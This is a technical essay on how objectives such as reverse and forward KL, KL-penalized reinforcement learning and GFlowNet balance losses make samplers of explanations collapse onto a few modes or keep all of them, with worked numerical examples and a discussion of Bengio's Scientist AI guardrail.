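# Mode-seeking and mass-covering objectives for training samplers of explanations

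## What a hypothesis sampler is trained to do

A hypothesis sampler is a program that takes some data or a question and draws a possible explanation at random, favoring good explanations over bad ones. A learned hypothesis sampler uses a neural network to do this. Its designers choose a score, or reward, R(x), which is a positive number that a computer can calculate for any explanation x. They then train the network to draw x with probability proportional to R(x). In Bayesian statistics, the score is the product of the prior (how plausible x was before seeing the data) and the likelihood (how probable the data would be if x were true). A sampler that matches this score draws from the Bayesian posterior, which gives the probability of each explanation after taking the data into account.

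Much of machine learning has the simpler aim of finding the x with the highest score, and samplers tend to drift towards doing the same. A network that should produce a range of explanations keeps producing the same one or two. The training objective may be the cause, since some objectives hardly penalize a network for leaving explanations out. But the correct distribution may itself put nearly all its probability on a few explanations, in which case the network is right to do the same. Or the other explanations may never have turned up in training, in which case even a good objective would not have helped.

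### Why sample when one could maximize

An explanation with two yes/no parts can be 00, 01, 10 or 11. Suppose the scores of these four explanations are 49, 1, 1 and 49. The partition function, Z, is the sum of the scores of all explanations, which here is 100. Dividing each score by Z gives probabilities of 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.49. These form the target distribution, which a faithful sampler reproduces. A mode is an explanation, or a cluster of similar ones, with high probability compared with its surroundings, so the modes here are 00 and 11.

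A maximizer returns either 00 or 11, depending on some accident of the search. Suppose a proposed action does harm only if 00 is true. The probability of harm is 0.49 under the target distribution, but either 0 or 1 under the single best explanation. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use a similar case in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. When two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, they want the network to give the averaged probability, but under ordinary training objectives it can score equally well by putting all its probability on one explanation.

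A second reason to sample has less to do with belief than with distrust of the score. Chemists who search for drugs often score a molecule by its estimated binding to a target protein. As Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) point out in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, that estimate contains errors and omits much of what matters in a body: the best binder may bind to many other proteins too and be toxic. A varied batch of high scorers is a hedge against this. A chemist can use a sampler whose proportions are somewhat off, provided that it finds all the different families of molecules, but an estimate of harm is only as accurate as the proportions. If the score is trustworthy and one answer is enough, a maximizer is sufficient.

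### Why train a network to do it

With four explanations, it is easy to compute Z and sample directly, but real spaces of explanations are too large for that. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues illustrates the problem with wet grass. It is easy to say how likely rain is to wet the grass, but computing the probability that it rained, given that the grass is wet, requires summing over all combinations of rain, snow, sprinklers and every other cause. The number of terms grows exponentially with the number of causes. The ratio of two explanations' probabilities is still easy to compute, because Z cancels and leaves the ratio of their scores.

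Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the classical method, needs only ratios of scores. The Metropolis version repeatedly proposes a small random change to the current explanation. It accepts the change if the score goes up; otherwise, it accepts with probability equal to the new score divided by the old. Over a long enough run, it visits explanations in proportion to their scores.

That can take a long time. Suppose each move in the example flips one of the two parts. From 00, both possible moves lead to an explanation with score 1, so the chain accepts one proposal in 49 on average. Once it has moved, it is as likely to return to 00 as to go on to 11. The trip from 00 to 11 therefore takes 100 steps on average, and it would take 9,802 if the two explanations in between scored 0.01 instead of 1. The review *MCMC for multi-modal distributions* (2025) says that for any algorithm that makes only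 local moves, crossing between modes becomes exponentially harder as the modes move apart or the valley between them deepens. The problem is worst when the modes are isolated, and a chain can travel further when other modes lie along the way. For modes arranged along a path, the bounds in *Decomposition Bounds for MCMC with Mixture Targets* (2026) have an exponential factor that depends on the gap between neighbours, but they depend only polynomially on the number of modes.

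The alternative is amortization, which means training a network once and then using it to draw samples with little computation for every later query. Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, compare this to schooling, where two decades of practice let a scientist quickly answer questions she would otherwise have to work out from scratch. An amortized sampler starts afresh at each draw, so it can return 00 and then 11 without passing through anything in between. However, it still has to find the modes during training.

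### How the sampler builds an explanation

Such networks usually assemble an explanation in steps. Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) illustrate this in their tutorial with a toy lego boat, whose blocks can be put together in many different orders. A trajectory is the sequence of partial objects from the empty start to the finished x. The forward policy gives the probability of each possible next step. The backward policy gives, for a given object, finished or not, the probability of each step that could have led to it. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) formally defines the forward policy as a family of conditional distributions over the states that can follow a given state, and the backward policy as one over the states that can precede it.

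Suppose that the sampler fills in the left part first. A faithful forward policy chooses 0 or 1 with probability 0.5 each. After a 0 it chooses a second 0 with probability 0.98, so it produces two 0s with probability 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49, which matches the target. To find such probabilities in a large space, *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) treats the set of all trajectories as a network of pipes. An amount Z flows in at the empty start, an amount R(x) flows out at each finished x, and the inflow equals the outflow at every partial object. In the example, 49 + 1 = 50 units flow through the partial explanation that begins with 0. The probability of a step is the flow along it divided by the flow through the object where it begins, which for the second 0 is 49/50. The paper proves that any flow with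 these properties yields a policy that draws x with probability R(x)/Z.

When the order of the parts is fixed, each object has only one possible predecessor, so the backward policy assigns that predecessor probability 1. The policy matters when several routes lead to the same object. Suppose a builder has two routes to 11 and one route to each of the others. A method that treated every route as a separate object would count the score of 11 twice and draw it with probability 98/149, about 0.66. The 2021 proof shows that, in general, such a method draws x in proportion to R(x) times the number of routes to x, and with molecules this exponentially favours the larger ones. A backward policy prevents the double counting by dividing the score of x among its routes.

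A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a step-by-step sampler of this kind. Its training penalizes violations of a balance condition, which may require inflow to equal outflow at each state or, as in the trajectory balance loss, apply to a whole trajectory. The sampler matches the target exactly if the network is flexible enough, the training trajectories can reach everything, and the loss falls to zero. Meeting the second requirement still involves the old problem of finding the modes. Bengio writes in the abstract of his talk *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference* that a GFlowNet does not have to mix between modes but, like reinforcement learning, needs an exploratory training policy to discover them.

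The first experiments were encouraging but limited. Bengio and colleagues built a four-dimensional grid with 4,096 cells and 16 modes near its corners, small enough to compute the target exactly, and lowered the score between the modes from 0.1 to 0.001. The MCMC sampler needed exponentially more samples than the GFlowNet to reach a given error, and it took much longer to visit every mode as the score between them fell. The GFlowNet was only slightly affected. They then generated molecules in a space of up to 10^16 states, which is too large to compute Z. The GFlowNet found more than 1,500 distinct molecular scaffolds with a score above 8, while an MCMC method found fewer than 100. The GFlowNet's 1,000 best molecules also resembled one another less, with a mean similarity of 0.44 against 0.59 for MCMC and 0.62 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.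 The grid experiment tested faithfulness to the target, but the molecule experiment tested only variety, which a sampler can achieve while still getting the proportions wrong.

*Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev et al., 2026) traces PPO's poor performance in the earlier comparison to its objective, which lacked a reward at each step equal to the logarithm of the backward probability and an entropy term that rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out. Without these terms, the optimal policy produces only the single x with the highest score. With both in place, at the right weight, the optimal policy samples each x with probability R(x)/Z, so a reinforcement learning algorithm can train a faithful sampler. The paper's version of PPO also did better than the established GFlowNet losses on a range of benchmarks.

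### The sampler in Bengio's "Scientist AI"

Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, sees this work as part of a plan for safer AI. A Scientist AI would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

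The 2025 design has two neural networks, a world model that proposes theories and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over them. Each theory is weighted by its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior times its likelihood, and the prior favours brevity. In an earlier post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggested a prior proportional to 2 to the power −L for a theory L bits long, so that every extra bit halves it. To approximate the posterior, Bengio and colleagues propose amortized methods, "including the GFlowNet objectives". They contrast reward maximization, which can settle on any one good solution, with reward matching, which aims to find all of them. Their main argument for such objectives is that the network converges to the desired probability, which it gives when the loss is exactly zero, except for queries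 that contradict themselves. The training examples come from the world model, so only computing power limits how close the network can get.

They acknowledge that practice is far from that limit. The methods had so far worked on specialized theories short enough for a small network to generate. They compare finding the modes to looking for all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter, where nobody can be sure of having found every mountain without standing on every spot. They suggest giving the system every theory that humans have already proposed, which guards against overlooking known explanations but does little to help find unknown ones.

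The follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), instead divides the work between a Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements, and an Explainer, a "learned amortized proposal model" that suggests which unobserved statements bear on a question. The Predictor estimates the probability that those statements are true, and the system averages over several sets of them. During training, the Explainer's proposals also determine which unobserved statements the Predictor learns about. The paper gives no formula for the Predictor's training objective, but requires it to be zero at the Bayesian posterior and positive everywhere else. It defines the Explainer by its job and does not specify its loss. It also forbids any training signal that depends on the consequences of deploying the system's answers.

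In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio says that the predictor is not trained by reinforcement learning, although GFlowNet training closely resembles it. His statement is mostly consistent with that resemblance, because the requirement on consequences excludes reward for effects on the world, whereas a GFlowNet's reward can be a score computed from a fixed dataset and a prior.

A narrowed sampler would cause different problems in the two designs. The 2025 version uses the frequencies of the sampled theories as probabilities. If the world model drew 11 with probability 0.97 and each of the others with 0.01, the estimated chance of harm in the example would fall from 0.49 to 0.01, and the guardrail would probably allow the action. In the 2026 version, the Predictor evaluates each statement separately, so a statement does not become more credible if the Explainer proposes it too often, but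 it cannot be included in the average if the Explainer never proposes it.

### Telling a sampler from a maximizer

Many objectives are zero only when the sampler matches its target. They differ when training stops short of zero, as it will in any large space, and the equations that hold at zero are of little use there. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) examines, among other questions, whether a small balance loss guarantees that a sampler is close to its target.

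The usual measure of the distance between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(a || b) is the average of log(a(x)/b(x)) over draws from a. It is zero if a and b agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. Reverse KL, KL(sampler || target), averages over the sampler's draws. It is mode-seeking because explanations the sampler never draws add nothing to the average, so missing a mode raises the divergence only a little, while placing probability where the target has almost none raises it a lot. Forward KL, KL(target || sampler), averages over draws from the target. It is mass-covering because missing a mode raises it a lot, while placing probability where the target has little raises it only a little. For a sampler that always returns 11, the reverse KL is log(1/0.49), about 0.71, and the forward KL is infinite. Both directions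 are commonly used. Variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, normally minimizes reverse KL and, as Jain and colleagues note, tends to drop most of the modes. *ALINE* (2025), an amortized method, fits its inference network by maximum likelihood to parameters and data simulated together, which minimizes forward KL.

Two simpler measures, entropy and the average score of the draws, show where a sampler stands between the target and a maximizer. Entropy is the average of −log q(x) over the sampler's own draws, where q(x) is the probability that it gives to x. It is high when the draws are spread out and zero when they are all the same. A faithful sampler's average score is the sum of R(x)² divided by Z, which comes to 48.04 in the example.

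| Sampler | Probabilities of 00, 01, 10, 11 | Entropy (natural log) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 25 |
| Target | 0.49, 0.01, 0.01, 0.49 | 0.79 | 48.04 |
| Low scorers dropped | 0.50, 0, 0, 0.50 | 0.69 | 49 |
| One mode nearly lost | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 | 0.17 | 48.04 |
| Maximizer | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 49 |

GFlowNets tend to begin near the top of this table. In the experiments in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023), the average score started well below the target's and rose very slowly, in some cases never reaching it. This is underfitting, the opposite of drift towards maximization. In the fourth row, the sampler almost never produces 00, but its average score exactly matches the target's, so the error is visible only in the entropy. Drift towards maximization puts the entropy below the target's and the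 average score above it. In this example, a training choice causes such drift if it pushes the entropy below 0.79 and the average score above 48.04.

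## Setting the target: when the right answer is already concentrated

If a target puts nearly all its probability on one explanation, a sampler that matches the target exactly will return that explanation almost every time. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) separate choosing a distribution that describes the desired behaviour from getting a network to approximate it. Better exploration or a larger network helps only with the approximation. If the designers chose a narrow distribution, these improvements bring the sampler closer to it.

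### Maximizing the expected score

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a network to raise the average score of its samples, which is highest when the network always produces the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would hold even with perfect exploration and a flawless score, because any probability on the second-best answer lowers the average.

If several explanations tie for the top score, the objective does not determine how often the network returns each one. In the example with scores 49, 1, 1 and 49, always returning 11 earns the same average score as returning 00 and 11 equally often. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the same problem for rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every distribution over correct answers then earns the maximum reward, however narrow it is, and the course of training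 determines which one the network learns.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out that course for a simplified sampler. It picks a finished outcome in a single step, and each outcome i has its own adjustable number z_i, called a logit. The probability p_i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of these exponentials. Training follows the exact gradient of the average score in continuous time, known as gradient flow, so there is no sampling noise. Write r_i for the score of outcome i and a_i for its advantage, which is r_i minus the sampler's current average score. The gradient with respect to z_i is p_i a_i. Since log(p_i/p_j) equals z_i − z_j, it follows that

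d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

Each outcome's update scales with its probability, so a small lead tends to grow. Suppose training starts with probabilities of 0.30 for 00, 0.20 for 11 and 0.25 for each of the other two. The average score is 25, so both modes have an advantage of 24. The update terms are 0.30 × 24 = 7.2 for 00 and 0.20 × 24 = 4.8 for 11, so 00 pulls further ahead even though their scores are equal.

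A lower-scoring outcome can also take the lead. If 11 scored 48 and started at 0.40 while 00 started at 0.10, the terms would be about 9.4 for 11 and 2.4 for 00. With exact gradients that lead is temporary, because the advantage of 11 turns negative once the average passes 48. But a real sampler learns only from its own draws, and it may have stopped drawing 00 by then.

The paper overstates its theorem in two places. Its abstract describes the log-ratio as changing linearly with the difference in scores, but the equation also contains the probabilities. If all scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change. If only the top scores are equal, the advantages shrink as the low scorers lose probability. In the example, the odds of 00 over 11 grow without limit, but ever more slowly, not exponentially as the paper suggests. Sinha and colleagues also write that the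 equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses and KL penalties, as long as the objective remains expected return. But adding such a term to the objective means it is no longer expected return, so the theorem doesn't apply. For instance, PPO with the right entropy and backward-policy terms has the proportional distribution as its optimum.

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each score by the outcome's current probability and treats that probability as a constant when taking the gradient. The logit z_i then changes at the rate r_i − p_i S, where S is the sum of all scores. This rate is zero at the proportional target, p_i = r_i/S. From the same starting point, the rates are 49 − 30 = 19 for 00 and 49 − 20 = 29 for 11, so the rarer mode catches up. Sinha and colleagues prove that the probabilities converge to the target. The flow matches gradient descent on the forward KL up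 to a constant factor.

The version for real networks modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which draws a group of answers to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The modified version estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in the group and sets a minimum for the estimate, so that rare outcomes do not receive enormous weights.

In one experiment, two outcomes have equal rewards, but 35 routes lead to the first and only 7 to the second. GRPO sampled both early in training but ended up producing almost only the first, despite an entropy bonus. The modified version kept producing both at comparable rates. In a larger grid with four symmetric modes, the modification reduced the distance to the proportional target from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, with 16 modes, the reduction was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

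The benchmark HypoSpace is closer to the work of a hypothesis sampler. It asks a language model for different explanations that fit the same observations, and its problems are small enough to list every valid answer. Sinha and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters on three kinds of problem and measured the share of valid answers that it recovered:

| Problem | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
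|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the results of interventions | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean formulas that fit inputs and outputs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains in coverage, though recovery does not measure whether the proportions are right. The comparisons also leave out an ordinary GFlowNet trained on a balance condition. The closest method they include is FlowRL, which adapts ideas from GFlowNets to reinforcement learning and did about as badly as GRPO.

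Estimating probabilities from a group has limits. In a group of four, any outcome that appears has an estimated frequency of at least one quarter, and recovery on the causal problems was only 17.6%, compared with the 43.9% reached with groups of 16. In a very large space, even 16 answers may all be different. Each then has an estimated frequency of 1/16, so the method divides every score by the same number and leaves their relative sizes unchanged.

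### The target of KL-regularized reinforcement learning

The usual way to stop a language model from collapsing during reinforcement learning is to penalize it for moving away from a reference distribution, normally the model as it was before this training. Let r(x) be the reward, q the sampler and ref the reference. The objective is

average of r(x) over draws from q − β KL(q || ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define a distribution G(x) = ref(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z, with Z chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. Writing out its divergence from q gives

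KL(q || G) = KL(q || ref) − (average of r(x))/β + log Z.

Multiplying by −β and rearranging shows that the objective equals β log Z − β KL(q || G). The first term does not depend on q, so the objective is highest when q equals G. Training with the penalty therefore fits q to G by minimizing the reverse KL.

In sampler terms, the score is ref(x) exp(r(x)/β). Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the reference as the prior and the exponential as the evidence. If r(x) is the log-likelihood and β is 1, G is the ordinary posterior.

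The ratio of two explanations' probabilities under G is the ratio of their reference probabilities times exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. If two explanations have equal reference probabilities and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.01 the odds in favour of the better one are e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. At β = 0.001, which *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes as a common setting, the same gap gives odds of about 10^43 to 1.

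Data can justify odds of 22,000 to 1. If 1,000 independent observations each favour one explanation by 0.01 in log-likelihood, the total gap is 10, which gives posterior odds of e^10. Reward model scores of 0.8 for one answer and 0.7 for another provide no comparable evidence, so near-certainty about the first answer comes from someone's choice of β.

A sampler can collapse even with the penalty, because a nonzero probability can be too small to matter. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that if the reference gives every action some probability, so does the optimum, and concludes that this prevents mode collapse. But at odds of 22,000 to 1, a thousand draws have less than a 5% chance of including the second explanation even once.

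Huang, Xu and Li (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They prove a theorem about strategies, which they define as groups of reasoning paths that training updates strengthen or weaken together. When the reward gap between the best strategy and the next best is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best one. This holds for both the KL penalty and a penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats its two distributions symmetrically. For two strategies with equal reference probabilities, the KL optimum gives the better one more than 99% of the probability once the gap exceeds 4.6β, which is 0.046 at β = 0.01.

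### Reversing the penalty

If the penalty is reversed to KL(ref || q), the target still concentrates on the best explanation when β is small, even though forward KL has a reputation for covering all the modes. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target becomes β ref(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where Λ is a constant larger than the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. As β shrinks, Λ approaches the highest reward, so the denominator for the best explanation becomes very small and its probability very large.

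For two explanations with equal reference probabilities and rewards of 1 and 0.9, the two targets give these odds in favour of the better one:

| β | Penalty KL(q \|\| ref) | Penalty KL(ref \|\| q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about 10^43 to 1 | 200 to 1 |

The reversed penalty still concentrates the target, but much more gently. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that the gradient of the objective with this penalty is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. Forward KL is known for covering mass when it is used to fit a given target, and this property does not automatically carry over to a penalty that helps define the target.

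### Equal rewards and unequal references

In mathematics and programming, a checker often gives every correct answer the same reward. The target then keeps the reference's odds between any two correct answers, for both directions of the penalty and for every β. If the reference produces one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does a perfectly trained sampler. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change this ratio.

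When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β determines which explanation is most likely. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this with two modes. The first had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of −4.05, and the second had a reward of 1 and a log reference probability of −5.95. They should be equally likely when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the experiment, the mode with the higher reference probability was more likely at β = 0.15, and the mode with the higher reward was more likely at β = 0.10.

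Whether keeping the reference odds is a fault depends on what the reference represents. In Bayesian inference, two explanations that fit the data equally well should keep their prior odds, so a sampler that evened them out would be wrong. But a language model's probabilities are a doubtful prior, because the model may assign a higher probability to one correct proof than another only because similar wording was more common in its training text.

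Fitting may also make the sampler narrower than its target. Dymetman proves that with rewards of 0 and 1, the target approaches the reference restricted to correct answers as β falls towards zero, and this can be very diverse. He then fitted a model that was too simple to represent the target. Nine of the 27 possible three-symbol sequences were correct, those with matching first and last symbols, but the model chose each symbol based only on the one before. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% of its probability to the single sequence 000. It gave almost none to six correct sequences that had about 49% of the probability under the restricted reference. Fitting also collapsed a model that could represent the target exactly, when β was small and gradient ascent started from the reference.

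### Changing the reward to even out the target

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good answers have the same probability under the target. The user first sets a threshold for a good answer. From the good answers in each training batch, the algorithm picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z. It then replaces the reward of every good answer x with

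r(z) + β (log ref(z) − log ref(x)).

Rewards below the threshold don't change. The added term is larger for answers that the reference rarely produces, and it exactly cancels the difference in reference probability. Suppose two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.75 and 0.05, both have a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. The first is the anchor and keeps its reward. The second gets 1 + 0.1 × log 15, or about 1.27, and the two become equally likely.

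In the simplest test, a language model had to output 1 or 2 at random and earned the full reward for either. Under the ordinary objective, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format. The ordinary target keeps the base model's odds between 1 and 2, so it cannot fully explain the failure unless those odds were already extreme.

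The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. On open-ended questions, the better version of MARA gave an average of 4.6 distinct answers in ten attempts, against 4.0 for GRPO, and scored 1.60 against 1.32 on a reward model not used in training. The answers' average distance in meaning was the same as with GRPO, and lower than before any reinforcement learning. In a search for molecules that had to bind a protein and be synthesizable, MARA found an average of 1,796 above the stricter score threshold, against 1,614 for REINVENT, the standard method. Results varied by several hundred molecules between runs.

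Sinha and colleagues report much larger gains over REINVENT on tasks with the same names. On ALL-AMIDE, at a score threshold of 0.80, their method found 1,478 molecules and REINVENT found one. But REINVENT found 5,433 in GX-Chen and colleagues' version of the task, which used a different protein and twice as many evaluations. The two remedies' results are therefore not comparable.

MARA suits a chemist who wants a varied batch of good candidates, but not a system that estimates probabilities, because it is designed to discard the prior and every difference in reward above the threshold. If the prior makes one explanation 15 times as likely as another, and both pass the threshold, MARA makes them equally likely.

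### Raising the score to a power

GFlowNet researchers usually adjust the target by sampling in proportion to R(x)^β. An exponent of 0 makes all explanations equally likely, 1 gives the original target, and larger values sharpen it until the sampler approaches a maximizer. The KL penalty coefficient is also written β, but a smaller coefficient sharpens the target, because exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β.

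Raising scores to a power never breaks exact ties. If 00, 01, 10 and 11 score 49, 1, 1 and 49, even a very large exponent leaves 00 and 11 with half the probability each. If 11 scored 48 instead, the odds of 00 over 11 would be 1.02 at exponent 1, about 1.9 at exponent 32 and 14 at exponent 128.

Large exponents are normal in practice. *Order-Preserving GFlowNets* (2023) compares exponents from 4 to 128 and finds that 8 to 32 work best. On a task of designing RNA that binds to a target, *Exploring Multiple High-Scoring Subspaces in Generative Flow Networks* (2026) reports that exponent 1 did much worse than 10 or 20. Exponent 20 gave the highest average reward but made training unstable, and 10 was best overall. According to *QGFN* (2024), diversity falls as the exponent rises because the network has less incentive to explore regions with middling scores.

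Researchers move away from exponent 1 because sampling in proportion to score can fail badly when poor candidates vastly outnumber good ones. In *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues (2025) consider a sampler that has just built the best possible sequence and must decide whether to stop. Suppose this sequence scores a million, and the only alternative is to add 20 more letters from an alphabet of four, which can be done in about 1.1 trillion ways. If each resulting sequence scores 1, a sampler that follows exponent 1 exactly stops with a probability of less than one in a million. At exponent 2 it stops about 48% of the time, and at exponent 3 almost always.

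Jiralerspong and colleagues attribute the problem to GFlowNets summing the scores of everything reachable from a partial object. Averaging the scores instead causes the opposite problem, because many poor completions dilute an excellent one. Their method interpolates between the sum and a weighted average, and it found better candidates than GFlowNets while keeping them diverse.

The million-point sequence is a weaker objection when the sampler draws beliefs. If a trillion weak explanations together have far more posterior probability than one strong explanation, then the strong one is probably false. It is better to correct the weak explanations' influence in the prior. Bengio suggests halving a theory's prior for each extra bit, which offsets the doubling in the number of possible theories. Raising the whole score to the third power is much cruder, because it cubes the prior and counts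 every observation three times, making the sampler more confident than it should be given the data.

The exponent does not have to be fixed before training. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023) trains one network for a range of temperatures. Lowering the temperature sharpens the target, as raising the exponent does. The network takes the temperature as an input, so a user can choose between variety and high scores when sampling.

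### What happens when the score is wrong

Suppose 100 explanations all deserve a score of 1, but one gets a 10 by mistake. Its share of the samples should be 1%, but at exponent 1 it is 10/109, or 9%. The share rises to 50% at exponent 2 and to 1,000/1,099, or 91%, at exponent 3, while a maximizer returns that explanation every time.

If a chemist makes and tests 50 molecules drawn at exponent 1, the mistake wastes about five of the tests, compared with all 50 under maximization. Sampling at exponent 1 also gives a more accurate estimate of harm. If the 99 correctly scored explanations predict harm and the wrongly scored one does not, the probability of harm should be 0.99. The sampler estimates 0.91 at exponent 1 and 0.09 at exponent 3, and a maximizer estimates zero.

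Overrating an explanation by a factor of c multiplies its odds by c^β at exponent β, so proportional sampling (β = 1) keeps the error at its original size, while a higher exponent magnifies it. How well proportional sampling protects against errors depends on which quantity it is proportional to. If the 100 explanations have equal reference probabilities and one receives a reward that is 0.1 too high, a KL penalty with coefficient 0.01 gives it 99.6% of the samples. That sampler is exactly proportional to its score, ref(x) exp(r(x)/0.01), but the exponential turns the 0.1 error into a factor of 22,000.

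Jiralerspong and colleagues give a more formal account of the protection. They build on a theorem that training with certain penalties, including entropy, is equivalent to maximizing the worst-case reward over a set of possible reward functions around the estimated one. The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is in that set.

Proportional sampling also fails if an error is large enough. If the faulty score is 1,000 instead of 10, the explanation makes up 91% of the samples at exponent 1. Many smaller errors can also cause this failure. If 10 of the 100 explanations wrongly score 10, together they make up 53% of the samples. If an error gives a true explanation a score of 0.01 instead of 1, that explanation appears about once in 10,000 samples.

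The protection also disappears if a user later selects by the same score. With the single error of 10, a batch of 50 draws has a 99% chance of containing the faulty explanation, so a user who keeps only the highest scorer will almost always pick it.

Experience with language models also suggests caution about the KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues that measured both the reward used in training and the true reward it was meant to represent. At the same distance from the original model, training with an explicit penalty produced more of the training reward than training without one, but no more of the true reward. On that evidence, stopping training early would have worked just as well.

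## Choosing between forward and reverse KL

A sampler may concentrate on a few explanations even when its target spreads probability over many. Training usually fits the sampler to the target by minimizing either reverse KL, which averages over the sampler's draws, or forward KL, which averages over the target's. The choice affects how quickly training recovers a missing mode and which approximation it reaches when the network cannot match the target.

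### How strongly each direction pulls back a missing mode

Let q_i be the probability of explanation i under the sampler and p*_i its probability under the target. We assume that each explanation has its own adjustable logit z_i. Increasing z_i raises log q_i at the rate 1 − q_i and lowers the log-probability of every other explanation at the rate q_i.

In the forward KL, the logits appear only in the terms −p*_j log q_j. Their rates of change add up to −p*_i(1 − q_i) + q_i(1 − p*_i), which simplifies to

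gradient of forward KL with respect to z_i = q_i − p*_i.

The reverse KL is the sampler's average of the log-ratio s_i = log(q_i/p*_i). A change in z_i alters both the log-ratios and the probabilities that weight them. The changes in the log-ratios average out to zero, because the probabilities must still sum to one. The changes in the weights leave

gradient of reverse KL with respect to z_i = q_i (s_i − s̄),

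where s̄ is the average log-ratio, in other words the reverse KL itself. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, gives the same two formulas. They assume a fixed target, so they do not describe the KL penalties that GX-Chen and colleagues analysed.

In the running example, the target gives 0.49 to each of 00 and 11 and 0.01 to each of 01 and 10. Consider a sampler that has nearly lost 00, with 0.97 on 11 and 0.01 on each of the others. The forward gradient for 00 is 0.01 − 0.49 = −0.48. For the reverse gradient, the log-ratio of 00 is log(0.01/0.49) = −3.89 and the average log-ratio is 0.62, which gives 0.01 × (−3.89 − 0.62), or about −0.045. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so both directions raise the probability of 00, but forward KL does so about ten times as strongly. If 00 loses still more probability to 11, the gap widens:

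| Sampler's probability of 00 | Forward gradient | Reverse gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.48 | −0.045 |
| 0.0001 | −0.49 | −0.0009 |
| 0.000001 | −0.49 | −0.000014 |

Each time the probability of 00 drops a hundredfold, its log-ratio grows by only 4.6, while the factor q_i that multiplies the log-ratio shrinks a hundredfold.

Reverse KL's weaker pull makes recovery very slow. When the target splits its probability equally between just two explanations, a sampler that follows the exact gradient in continuous time takes about 620 units of time under reverse KL to raise its probability of one explanation from 0.0001 to 0.27, compared with about 9 under forward KL.

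Real training is harder still, because a network estimates the reverse KL gradient from its own samples. An explanation that the network samples with probability 0.0001 has about a 1% chance of appearing in a batch of 100. As Feng, Lai and colleagues (2026) note in *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation*, a mode that the sampler never produces contributes nothing to the gradient.

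### Reverse KL as maximization plus entropy

Since the target probability of x is R(x)/Z, its logarithm is log R(x) − log Z. Substituting this into the reverse KL gives

KL(sampler || target) = −(average of log R(x)) − (entropy of the sampler) + log Z,

where the average is over the sampler's draws. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses the same split for a penalty towards a reference model. The last term does not depend on the sampler, so training can ignore it and needs only the sampler's own draws and their scores. This is the great practical convenience of reverse KL.

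Minimizing reverse KL differs from maximizing the average log-score only in the entropy term. A sampler that always returns the same explanation x has zero entropy, so its reverse KL is log Z − log R(x), which is lowest when x is the highest-scoring explanation. Forward KL can't be used to rank such samplers, because it is infinite for all of them if the target gives some probability to more than one explanation.

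A more flexible sampler can return 00 and 11 equally often instead of always returning 11. This leaves the average log-score at log 49 and raises the entropy by log 2, so the reverse KL falls from 0.71 to 0.02. Reverse KL therefore favors keeping both modes when the sampler can represent them.

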